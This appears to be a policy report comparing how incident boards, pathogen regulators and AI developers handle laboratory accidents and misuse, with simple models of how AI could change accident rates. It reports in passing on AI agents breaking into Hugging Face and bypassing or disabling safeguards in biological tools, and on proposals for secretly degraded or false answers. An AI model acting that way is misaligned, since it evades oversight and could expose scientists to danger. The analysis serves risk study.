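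Greene wants clearer rules that limit the board's reviews to specific incidents with serious, widespread effects on security and the economy, where the board can learn something that others cannot. His examples are mostly attacks, but his test could also fit CrowdStrike's faulty update, which disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike's own report explained the technical fault well. An outside board could also have reported why managers had accepted a release process without stages, and whether other security companies had the same weakness.

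He also wants the board to have a limited power to compel evidence, and more distance from CISA, the agency that helps companies under attack. During the telephone intrusions, companies feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. Greene was astonished that they were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA. A company needs to be able to ask for help in an emergency without worrying that what it says will appear in a public report.

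Another proposal, a bill from Senator Ed Markey, would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could presumably examine the Hugging Face intrusion, which was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, but probably no one would yet be responsible for investigating a faulty update that involved no AI or intruder.

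### Laboratory accidents

American laboratories report accidents and suspected thefts involving the most dangerous pathogens on the same form. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, regulates listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release of a listed agent must notify the program immediately. After a theft or loss, the completed form is due within seven days, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

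A release means that somebody may have been exposed at work or that the agent got past the first layer of containment. The program receives reports of both accidents and possible crimes and sends them to different specialists. If a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle, the program reviews the case as a possible exposure. If a vial is missing from the freezer, the program also notifies the FBI.

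In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, such as a laboratory using up a sample without updating its inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material. Employers provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after releases, but nobody fell ill.

Most releases happened outside the laboratories that the program inspects. Its 230 registered organisations reported 83 releases, and unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories, reported 190. A hospital technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a listed pathogen. More than 90% of the people who received monitoring or treatment worked at unregistered organisations. Better routine precautions in hospitals might therefore prevent more exposures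 than tighter rules for specialist laboratories.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) reports 158 releases and 13 losses in 2020. The rise to 273 does not show that laboratories became more careless, because the total also depends on how many infected patients hospitals test and how reliably they report.

The absence of thefts is similarly weak evidence. A thief could take a trace of bacteria and grow more elsewhere, leaving every vial in place. Nuclear material does not multiply, so an inventory is a much better way to detect its theft.

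The Federal Select Agent Program has to report to Congress every year and has also published an annual report since 2016. The latest covers 2024 and came out in September 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. It gives totals and typical causes, such as bites, spills and torn gloves, but does not say how many releases each caused, so it would be of little help to a laboratory manager deciding whether to spend money on safer needles or better gloves.

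Several kinds of accident fall outside the program:

- A pathogen may not be on the list. The ordinary virus that causes COVID-19 is not, although certain laboratory-made hybrids of it are.
- A near miss need not be reportable. A spill that stays inside a safety cabinet and exposes nobody is not a release.
- Private work escapes most other federal oversight. Companies and charities that hold listed agents must register, and they make up 22% of registered organisations. But as Batalis points out, the other main federal controls apply only to research with federal funding.

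A laboratory may fail to report an infection even when the law requires it. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not report it until a campaign group began asking for its records the following year. The government suspended the university's work with listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

### A biosafety agency or an independent investigator

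Some biosafety specialists have proposed a single national agency for biosafety and biosecurity. Such an agency could apply one set of rules to every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, whoever funds the work. It could also end the awkward arrangement in which the departments that run the Select Agent Program own laboratories that the program regulates. Batalis describes American responsibilities for biological risks as fragmented and calls for better coordination, which might be possible without a new agency.

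Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act is narrower. It would create an independent board to decide whether the government may fund certain high-risk biological research. The board might prevent some accidents by stopping experiments before they start, but it would not cover privately funded work, and its main job would not be to investigate failures elsewhere.

The problem at Texas A&M was that the people who receive a laboratory's report can also punish the laboratory, and a new regulator would not solve this. The National Transportation Safety Board avoids much of this conflict because it cannot fine an airline, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence when they sue for damages. If the attorney general decides that a crash may have been a crime, the FBI takes the lead. A similar board for laboratories could investigate accidents without first settling whether someone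 caused them deliberately.

Such a board might have few cases. None of the 273 releases in 2024 caused an illness, and investigating every spilled dish in depth would waste the board's time. Greene describes the same problem at the CSRB, which needed skilled staff during reviews but had little for them to do in between. He proposes copying transport investigators, who spend quiet periods analysing trends and checking whether anyone has followed their recommendations.

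A laboratory board would have more to study if it also looked at near misses. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Laboratories could use a similar scheme for mislabelled samples and spills inside cabinets. The scheme would be cheaper than a new regulator and could start sooner, but it would not give anyone the power to enter a laboratory that refused to take part.

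### When to keep a weakness secret

Investigators of an attack often find a weakness that other organisations share. Publishing it can help the next attacker, but keeping it secret leaves the others exposed. The right choice depends largely on whether the investigators can warn those organisations privately.

Suppose 50 sites have the same faulty lock, and each site has a 1% chance per year of an attack that exploits it. Publishing the fault raises the chance to 5% at any site that has not fixed it. Once the sites know about the fault, 45 replace the lock after a month and five never do. The table gives the expected number of attacks across all 50 sites.

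| What the investigators do | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Publish at once | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Tell the sites, then publish after a month | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Tell only the sites | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In this example, a private warning is by far the best choice and telling nobody is the worst, but the ranking depends on the numbers. If publication raised the chance of an attack to 10%, publishing immediately would be worse than silence in the first year and no better afterwards. Publication could also shame the last five sites into replacing their locks, but four of them would have to do so for publication to match a private warning in later years.

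Nuclear regulators know where every power reactor is, so they can usually warn all the operators privately. The makers of popular free software often have no list of their users, so they have to warn them by publishing the flaw, ideally once a fix is ready. Laboratory oversight falls between the two, because the Select Agent Program can contact its 230 registered organisations but cannot rely on that list to reach every hospital that might receive a dangerous sample.

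When a warning is private, outsiders cannot check whether anyone acted on it. Japan's nuclear regulator knew the details of the American B.5.b measures and did nothing with them. Officials may also use secrecy to hide embarrassment. Publishing how many sites had a serious weakness and how many have fixed it, without naming the sites or describing the weakness, would partly address these problems. In 2023, the IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security similarly called for more non-sensitive information, including on progress towards the goals the two fields share. Once every site has fixed the weakness, there is much less reason to withhold the remaining details.

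## Where AI biosecurity puts its effort

The Federal Select Agent Program deals with both accidents and thefts, but AI developers' rules on dangerous biology mostly concern people who want to make a weapon. Some AI laws have the same focus, although a few texts also mention accidents.

### What triggers a developer's safeguards

Large AI developers publish policies that tie a model's abilities to the protections it needs. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model's biological abilities could help someone build dangerous weapons, the company must add stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run the model).

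Anthropic has two thresholds for chemistry and biology, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the ability to replace, for a well-resourced team, the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon of this kind.

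Anthropic applied these thresholds throughout 2026. It treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. For the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, it asked how much the model would help "threat actors" who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and judged that help limited. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision in May changed the threshold for new weapons to follow the threat of concern more closely, though that threat was still a weapon.

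The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use laboratory tools to complete the whole process of engineering a threat without human intervention. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 lists its biological threshold under misuse.

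None of these thresholds depends on whether a model gives safe advice to a well-meaning scientist. Suppose one model greatly improves a novice's chance of making a weapon but gives dangerous advice on handling samples only once in 10,000 answers, while a second doesn't help the novice but gives such advice once in 100 answers. A weapons threshold would restrict only the first model, but if laboratories asked each model a million questions, the first would give 100 dangerous answers and the second 10,000.

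Test results can therefore mean opposite things for misuse and for accidents. The Virology Capabilities Test asks specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions within their own areas of expertise. The model's lead over the experts is a concern for misuse, while the concern for accidents is how many of the 56.2% of answers it got wrong would put a scientist in danger. The score does not show that, since many wrong answers would only waste time.

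The autonomous part of OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to covering accidents, since a system that can engineer a pathogen without human intervention might do so because of a badly worded instruction. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues thought an earlier version of OpenAI's framework was starting to address capabilities relevant to "accidental or deliberate misuse", whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time, which relied on a set of questions about bioweapons, seemed to focus only on weapons development.

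These policies deal with catastrophes, so they don't show everything the companies do. A developer could test its models' everyday laboratory advice as part of ordinary quality control without mentioning it there. But the policies' thresholds determine when a company must add protections or hold back a model, and the companies have made no comparable promise about accidents.

Government testing has also emphasized attacks. In October 2024 a US national security memorandum called for classified tests of whether AI models could generate or worsen "deliberate" biological threats, as Pannu and colleagues note.

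### The industry's list of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published a list of biological safeguards in July 2025. It limited the list to deliberate misuse, and to severe, large-scale cases such as the creation and use of a bioweapon. The list has 21 entries in five groups:

- limiting what a model knows, for example by removing pathogen engineering protocols from its training data;
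- training it to refuse harmful requests;
- monitoring what users ask and what the model answers;
- controlling who can use it;
- supporting defences elsewhere, such as the checks that DNA suppliers make on their orders.

Accidents come up only in passing. The forum says refusal training may also teach a model to give "appropriate warnings about biosafety", which could help a careless scientist as well as discourage a malicious one. It also suggests safety and security audits for automated laboratories that accept work from outside customers.

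Some other entries would probably prevent accidents too, although the forum recommends them for other reasons. Staged deployment, for example, gives the developer a chance to notice bad laboratory advice before most users see it, much as CrowdStrike's staged releases now limit the damage from a faulty update.

Identity checks are less useful against accidents because they are meant to keep out people with bad intentions, and a verified virologist can still spill a sample. In 2024 Anthropic planned to let some partners use its models with adjusted safeguards after checking whether the partners were trustworthy enough and their work was beneficial. Neither check would establish whether a partner's laboratory was careful. A vetted laboratory might therefore get more help with dangerous work even if no regulator had checked its accident record.

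Two of the proposed safeguards could cause accidents. In "false learning", a developer trains a model on plausible but wrong information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker's attempt fails. In "tar pitting", the system secretly gives slower or worse answers to users it detects as suspicious. The forum describes both as experimental or proposed, and warns that they could mislead legitimate researchers.

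Even a small error rate could make this a serious problem, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose 100,000 honest scientists and ten would-be attackers ask about a pathogen, and a detector flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the scientists. The system then gives wrong answers to nine attackers and 1,000 scientists. Scientists who were refused an answer would be annoyed but could look elsewhere, whereas some of those secretly given the wrong way to make a sample safe might handle live virus without knowing it. False learning avoids the detector's mistakes by giving the same wrong information to everyone who asks.

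Locked doors pose the same problem in nuclear plants. They can delay intruders, but they can also trap an operator in a stairwell, though the operator can at least see that the door is locked. In AI biosecurity, refusal seems much safer unless a developer can be almost certain who is asking.

### AI agents in the laboratory

A year later, in July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum turned to AI agents that operate specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* describes two main dangers. Agents may let people with little training use advanced tools, and they may help experts design more harmful pathogens than they could alone.

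Besides human attackers, the brief considers one other threat, loss of control, in which an AI system carries out biological work with little human involvement and people find its harmful activity hard to detect or interrupt. If no person intended the harm, this would be an accident, like OpenAI's test agents breaking into Hugging Face. The brief does not discuss the more ordinary case of a scientist who trusts an agent's mistaken plan and carries it out.

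The forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual biological tools. The forum worries that this could help an attacker, but it could also lead to an accident. A well-meaning scientist might be relying on the same safeguard to catch a dangerous design. If an agent bypassed it, she would be worse off than if the tool had never had one, because she would think the design had been checked.

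For higher-risk work, the forum suggests access restrictions, additional authorisation, logging and human review. Human review could catch honest mistakes as well as malicious plans if the reviewer looks for both. A reviewer who checks only whether the customer is legitimate could approve an experiment that needs a better-equipped laboratory than the customer has.

In their September 2026 review of AI and biosecurity, Chan and colleagues give a clearer example of an accident. An automated laboratory set to maximise some measured property could produce something hazardous because its goal was badly defined, even though nobody meant harm. For example, a scientist who wants to make a vaccine cheaper might ask for a virus that grows well in cell cultures and forget to rule out changes that also make it spread more easily. They note that nobody has yet documented such a failure in a real biological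 laboratory. They recommend human authorisation before safety-critical steps, limits on what the AI agent can do alone, and detailed logs.

### Accidents in AI law

The laws on advanced AI differ on whether the biological harm they describe includes accidents. Suppose a university scientist asks a general-purpose AI model how to kill the virus in a sample, and the model's instructions are wrong. Live virus leaves the laboratory, and the outbreak kills 200 people. The table shows how this case fits the biological harm each text describes, assuming the text applies to the model's developer.

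| Text | Biological harm it describes | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Enabling "attacks or accidents" | Probably |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Creation or use of a weapon | Probably not |

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Because the code mentions accidents, signatories have a reason to consider honest mistakes when they assess biological risk. But the risks it then details are lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact from weapons and dangerous materials. A developer could easily do most of its testing on misuse and believe that it had complied with the code.

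The AI Act is broader once something has gone wrong. Its definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The EU's NIS2 directive similarly covers computer disruptions whatever their cause. But the AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues point out. A specialised model used only in laboratories may therefore fall outside the Act, even though its errors would go straight into experiments.

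California's law requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of several listed ways, which include a model helping with a weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. An outbreak might therefore qualify if an AI agent escaped control and started it, but would not if the cause was a wrong answer from a model that stayed under control.

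New York's legislature passed an act with a similar structure in 2025, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Besides weapons, the act covered a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, including crimes of recklessness or gross negligence. This could cover some accidents in automated laboratories, but not the scientist's, because she did the work herself. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

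The two American states' AI laws cover accidents, but mainly those in which the AI system acts by itself. Accidents in which a person follows an AI system's bad advice will probably be more common for the foreseeable future, because most laboratories still rely on people to do the physical work.

### The American order on biological research

American policy on biology itself treats accidents and attacks together much more often. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It mainly covers gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Chan and colleagues report that the order required agencies to stop funding some of this research by foreign organisations, and to suspend other dangerous gain-of-function research that was federally funded until a new oversight policy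 was ready.

The new policy followed in July 2026. It prohibits federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain international research. It also sets up risk-based oversight for other life-science work.

A funding ban prevents both accidents and thefts, because a pathogen that nobody makes cannot leak or be stolen. It also prevents any useful results the banned experiments would have produced, so it makes sense only for a small part of biology. Like most federal controls on laboratories, it does not cover privately funded work.

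The order would apply to the scientist in the example only if her work was gain-of-function research, regardless of whether her instructions came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Biology regulators can therefore control an experiment without assessing the AI that helped to plan it, and California can regulate the AI developer without considering most laboratory accidents. Neither system clearly covers faulty laboratory advice from an AI model.

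Earlier American policy had begun to connect accidents and attacks. In May 2024 the White House science office recommended oversight of computer models that could enable the design of new biological agents or more dangerous pandemic pathogens. A 2023 executive order also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than $10^{23}$ computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Under the reporting rule, the government would have learned which models were large, but not how well they protected a scientist from mistakes.

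### Work that covers both

Pannu and colleagues give accidents more weight than most writers on AI and biology do. They start from decades of debate about dual-use research (research that can do both good and harm), in which scientists considered accidental releases as well as misuse. They want developers to test whether an AI model could help create something that spreads like a pandemic among people, animals or plants, and the same test covers both accidents and attacks.

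They also prefer to test models for dangerous abilities instead of keeping a list of dangerous pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it can miss a new threat. A test of whether a model can make a virus more transmissible would also apply to viruses that the Select Agent Program leaves out, such as the one that causes COVID-19.

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their emphasis differs from that of traditional biosafety, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. They emphasize pandemics because a very large harm can outweigh many small ones even if it is rare. If a group of laboratories had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. The same laboratories might have dozens of minor exposures a year without any deaths.

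This is a good reason to test for pandemic risks first when there isn't time to test for everything. It also means the paper's priorities would leave out most laboratory accidents. The releases reported to the Select Agent Program in 2024, for example, made nobody ill.

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself create a risk of accidents. To find out whether a model's design for a virus or protein works, scientists currently have to make it and test it in a laboratory. A developer testing thoroughly for misuse could therefore end up making something dangerous. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests for this reason, which would measure the relevant ability with something less dangerous.

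The Federation of American Scientists drew up five policy options after its 2025 roundtable, where more than 50 experts discussed accidents as well as misuse:

- a government programme to test quickly how much AI helps with biological tasks;
- long-term research on the same question;
- stronger screening of DNA orders;
- access to biological AI abilities that depends on the level of risk;
- better coordination among federal agencies.

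None is specifically about laboratory accidents. Better coordination could help with them, as could the research if it also measured mistakes. But the federation describes the research mainly as a way to measure "uplift", the extra help that AI gives.

The experts supported some measures that work whatever the cause, including disease surveillance, incident response and preparedness. The federation's list has no separate option for these measures. They also have practical problems. For example, BioWatch, an American system for detecting a biological attack in a city's air, has often raised false alarms because of natural microbes.

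Chan and colleagues distinguish accidents from misuse early in their review, but they organise much of their analysis around misuse. In their main table, they rate ten uses of AI in biology and give a "misuse pathway" for each, but include no matching column for accidents. They rate automated experiments as high risk because the danger grows as the system acts more independently. The controls they suggest, such as human authorisation and logging, would help against both accidents and misuse.

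They also cite a study in which 76% of 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organisations called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern. They give no figure for accidents, so we can't tell whether misuse or accidents worried the participants more.

### Reasons for putting misuse first

Writers on AI and biology give or suggest three reasons for concentrating on misuse. The most important is severity, since someone who releases a pathogen deliberately can choose one that spreads and try to infect as many people as possible. The second is what AI developers can control. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they do not control the physical materials needed to make a biological threat, but they can train a model to refuse a request and monitor how people use it. The third is that laboratories already have their own regulators and review committees. A background paper for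 the federation's roundtable lists the Select Agent Program and several policies on risky research among existing protections and describes safeguards on AI models as the newest kind.

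## How AI could change the number of laboratory accidents

AI could greatly increase or reduce the number of laboratory accidents. It may let more people do more experiments, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. It may also catch their mistakes, or take over the steps where they are most likely to get hurt. If AI has little effect on the number of accidents, AI developers can reasonably leave them to laboratory regulators.

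### More experiments, each of them safer

A simple model separates these effects. The expected harm to people outside laboratories in a year is

$$N \times r \times e \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of experiments with hazardous agents, $r$ is the chance of an accident in each, $e$ is the share of accidents in which the agent escapes from the laboratory, and $h$ is the average harm an escape does. The first two terms multiplied together give the expected number of accidents, much as nuclear analysts multiply the frequency of a power cut by the chance that the backups fail.

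Suppose AI multiplies the number of experiments by $k$ and the number of accidents per experiment by $m$. The number of accidents then changes by a factor of $k \times m$, so it falls only if $m$ is below $1/k$.

For example, laboratories that do 10,000 experiments a year, with one accident per 1,000 experiments, have 10 accidents a year. If AI triples the number of experiments and halves the accident rate, they do 30,000 experiments with one accident per 2,000, and the number of accidents still rises to 15. The table shows other cases.

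| Experiments multiplied by | Cut in the rate needed to keep accidents at 10 | Accidents if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 67% | 15 |
| 5 | 80% | 25 |
| 10 | 90% | 50 |

The extra experiments could be worthwhile even if they caused more accidents. Many people would accept 50% more accidents if three times as many experiments produced far more vaccines and medicines. But people who live near a laboratory bear the total risk, so a lower risk per experiment does not protect them if the total goes up.

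The accident rate also depends on who does the work. Suppose the laboratories in the example double their work and halve their accident rate, so they still have 10 accidents. Suppose also that AI enables newcomers to do 2,000 experiments, with one accident in every 200, which adds another 10. The total number of accidents has doubled, but the average rate across all 22,000 experiments is about 9% lower than before, so a regulator who watched only the average would think safety was improving.

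GovAI expects AI to bring in newcomers of this kind, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them. People who try to make weapons have accidents too. An anthrax leak from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. A safeguard that stops a would-be attacker from starting therefore also prevents some accidents.

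### Infections and escapes on record

An estimate of the present accident rate would start with past accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. It draws on published cases found in medical papers, two biosafety databases and a disease-alert service.

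Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. One common bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, raised this figure considerably. It accounted for 154 of the 309 infections, including 109 from a single outbreak among American students and laboratory workers. Procedural errors caused only about 41% of the other infections.

The difference affects how much AI could help. Suppose AI eliminated every procedural error but affected no other cause. With the 69% figure, infections would still rise if laboratories did more than about 3.3 times as much work. With the 41% figure, the threshold would be about 1.7 times as much.

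The largest escape in the review happened in 2019, when a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and the *Brucella* bacteria that escaped infected 10,528 people. That is 34 times the total number of laboratory infections the review found in more than 20 years.

The review has large gaps, as Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on cases that laboratories chose to publish, and laboratories are probably more likely to publish serious ones. It leaves out people who were exposed but did not become infected. Doctors can also miss a laboratory infection when the same disease is already spreading in the community.

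The number of infections a review finds depends heavily on its search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice as many as the earlier review found, and the longer period is unlikely to account for the difference. The paper also describes most causes as unknown or under-reported, which is another reason to be careful with the 69% figure.

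Nobody knows how many experiments the world's laboratories did in those years, so neither total can be converted into an accident rate. The 309 infections would be about one in 32,000 experiments if laboratories did 10 million experiments with hazardous agents, and about one in 3 million if they did a billion. The same problem makes it impossible to compare countries. The United States had 238 of the infections and China had 11, but the difference could reflect the number of laboratories, their safety, or how willing they were to publish.

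### Error rates from other industries

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and the National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. When the firm tried to calculate the risk of a laboratory accident, it found that the denominator was missing.

Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, completed in 2016, owed much of its method to nuclear power, and its references include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on fault trees. Like nuclear regulators, the firm treated accidents and attacks differently. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the assessment as quantitative for accidents but only "semi-quantitative" for biosecurity.

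The firm found that human error contributed most to the risk of accidents. It estimated that a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But it had almost no data on how often people in laboratories make mistakes. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, say they found only one source of error measurements from biological laboratories, and the paper they cite for it is about animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota.

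Gryphon therefore borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (Klotz, 2019) adds transport and the chemical industry to the list. These industries have studied human error for decades, so their figures were probably the best available. But a technician in thick gloves may make mistakes at a different rate than a pilot or a reactor operator.

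The National Institutes of Health had wanted an estimate of absolute risk, but Gryphon could estimate only relative risk, comparing research on modified viruses with research on natural ones. Borrowed data are much more reliable for this comparison. If the borrowed rates are three times too high for both kinds of research, both absolute risks will be three times too high, but their ratio will still be correct.

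Whether AI will raise or lower the number of accidents is also a relative question, since it depends only on $k \times m$. Analysts could answer it without knowing today's accident rate if they could measure how AI changes that rate. Data from other fields, such as nuclear power, are of little use for this, because the chance that a reactor operator misreads a dial is a poor guide to the chance that a scientist follows a chatbot's wrong instruction.

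### How much more work

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the idea to two machines he helped build. Adam worked out the functions of yeast genes, and Eve later screened compounds for possible drugs. He writes that automated experimentation has expanded rapidly since the 2010s in chemistry, materials science, biology and engineering. Language models can now plan the work and operate the equipment, and he expects thousands of AI scientists could one day work on the same problem.

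This suggests that $k$ will be well above 1 for science as a whole, but $N$ counts only experiments with hazardous agents. Adam's experiments on baker's yeast would not have added to $N$, no matter how many it did. Growth in laboratories that design battery materials or study harmless microbes is therefore weak evidence of how much work with dangerous pathogens will grow. There seems to be no published count of self-driving laboratories that handle such pathogens.

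AI could also reduce the number of hazardous experiments. A system that chooses each experiment well may reach an answer in fewer attempts, and a good simulation can replace some physical tests. If each question needs half as many experiments, laboratories could study twice as many questions without more accidents. But if research becomes cheaper, laboratories may study five times as many questions, and accidents would then probably increase.

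Remote laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers elsewhere, could raise the average standard of work. In the earlier example, if the newcomers sent all their experiments to laboratories that have one accident per 2,000 experiments, they would cause one accident instead of 10. But the staff would need to know what they were handling, and a customer who relied on AI for the design might not be able to tell them.

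### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus, using low-hazard materials. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

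AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. Participants in the AI group were also more likely to start each task, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of them reached the step.

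These results suggest that AI could either reduce or increase accidents. People who need fewer attempts for each success have fewer chances to spill something. But people who start more tasks and get further with them spend more time handling the materials. So AI could lead beginners to do more lab work and have more accidents, even if it helps few of them finish.

The trial does not show whether AI made the beginners more careful or more careless, because Hong and colleagues report success, progress, time and number of attempts, but not spills, exposures or other safety errors. All participants had safety training before the trial, so even a full count of errors might have been a poor predictor of how safely someone would work alone in a garage.

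In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise bad answers, whereas experts can discard them. Bad answers wasted time in this trial, but in work with a dangerous pathogen they could lead to someone being exposed.

The companies have since released much more capable models, which may give fewer wrong answers but may also help more beginners reach the stage where a mistake is dangerous.

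### Whether models notice hazards

The best available evidence on the error rate comes from tests of what models know about laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The questions cover chemistry, physics and general laboratory safety as well as biology. The table shows the best score on each of three parts of the test.

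| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering written multiple-choice questions | 86.55% | GPT-4o |
| Predicting the consequences of an action | 85.85% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Identifying the hazards in a scenario | 67.85% | GPT-4o-mini |

Even the best model missed about a third of the hazards. The models averaged 70% on listing the most common hazards but scored only 53% on hazards from improper operation. This is worrying because procedural errors are the leading cause of infections in the review by Blacksell and colleagues. The models did better in biology than in chemistry.

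GPT-4o-mini probably ranked first partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. Letting models consult reference material often lowered their scores.

The top-scoring models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the others are older, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The scores also don't directly predict accident rates, because a scientist may notice a hazard that the model misses.

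Suppose a scientist working alone notices 80% of hazards, a figure chosen for illustration, and an AI model notices 68%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.32, or about 6%, instead of the scientist's 20%. If the scientist trusts the model and stops checking, they miss 32%. She could become less careful and the two together would still miss fewer hazards than she originally did alone, as long as she noticed more than about 38% herself. In practice she probably has less room to become careless, because hazards that are hard for a person to spot may also be hard for the model.

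How much scientists trust models therefore matters as much as the scores. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at least three out of five. Experience may reduce that trust. In the trial of novices, people who used AI thought it less helpful by the end than near the start.

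### How AI could make laboratories safer

If people cause most accidents, automating some of their work should prevent many of them. Robots do not get tired or skip steps to finish sooner. They also cannot catch a disease, so even if they spilled samples as often as technicians do, fewer people would become infected. Using robots to handle needles would also avoid needlestick injuries, which caused 7% of the infections in the 2023 review.

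People would still have to load, clean and repair automated laboratory machines. A technician who opens a jammed machine may face an unfamiliar spill in a place that is hard to reach, and she may be out of practice if she rarely works with the pathogen. Automation could replace many small exposures with fewer that are harder to handle.

Software can also enforce procedures. It could prevent an experiment from starting until a worker confirms that the safety cabinet is on, or monitor a camera feed and warn a worker who is about to remove a glove too soon. Gryphon's estimate for the airflow alarm suggests that automating the response to alarms could be especially valuable, because the person responding is much less reliable than the fan.

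Some of these gains do not need AI. A barcode scanner that rejected expired disinfectant might have prevented the Lanzhou escape. The factory could have installed one in 2019, so the obstacle was probably management rather than technology. A badly managed laboratory could also switch off an AI system's warnings.

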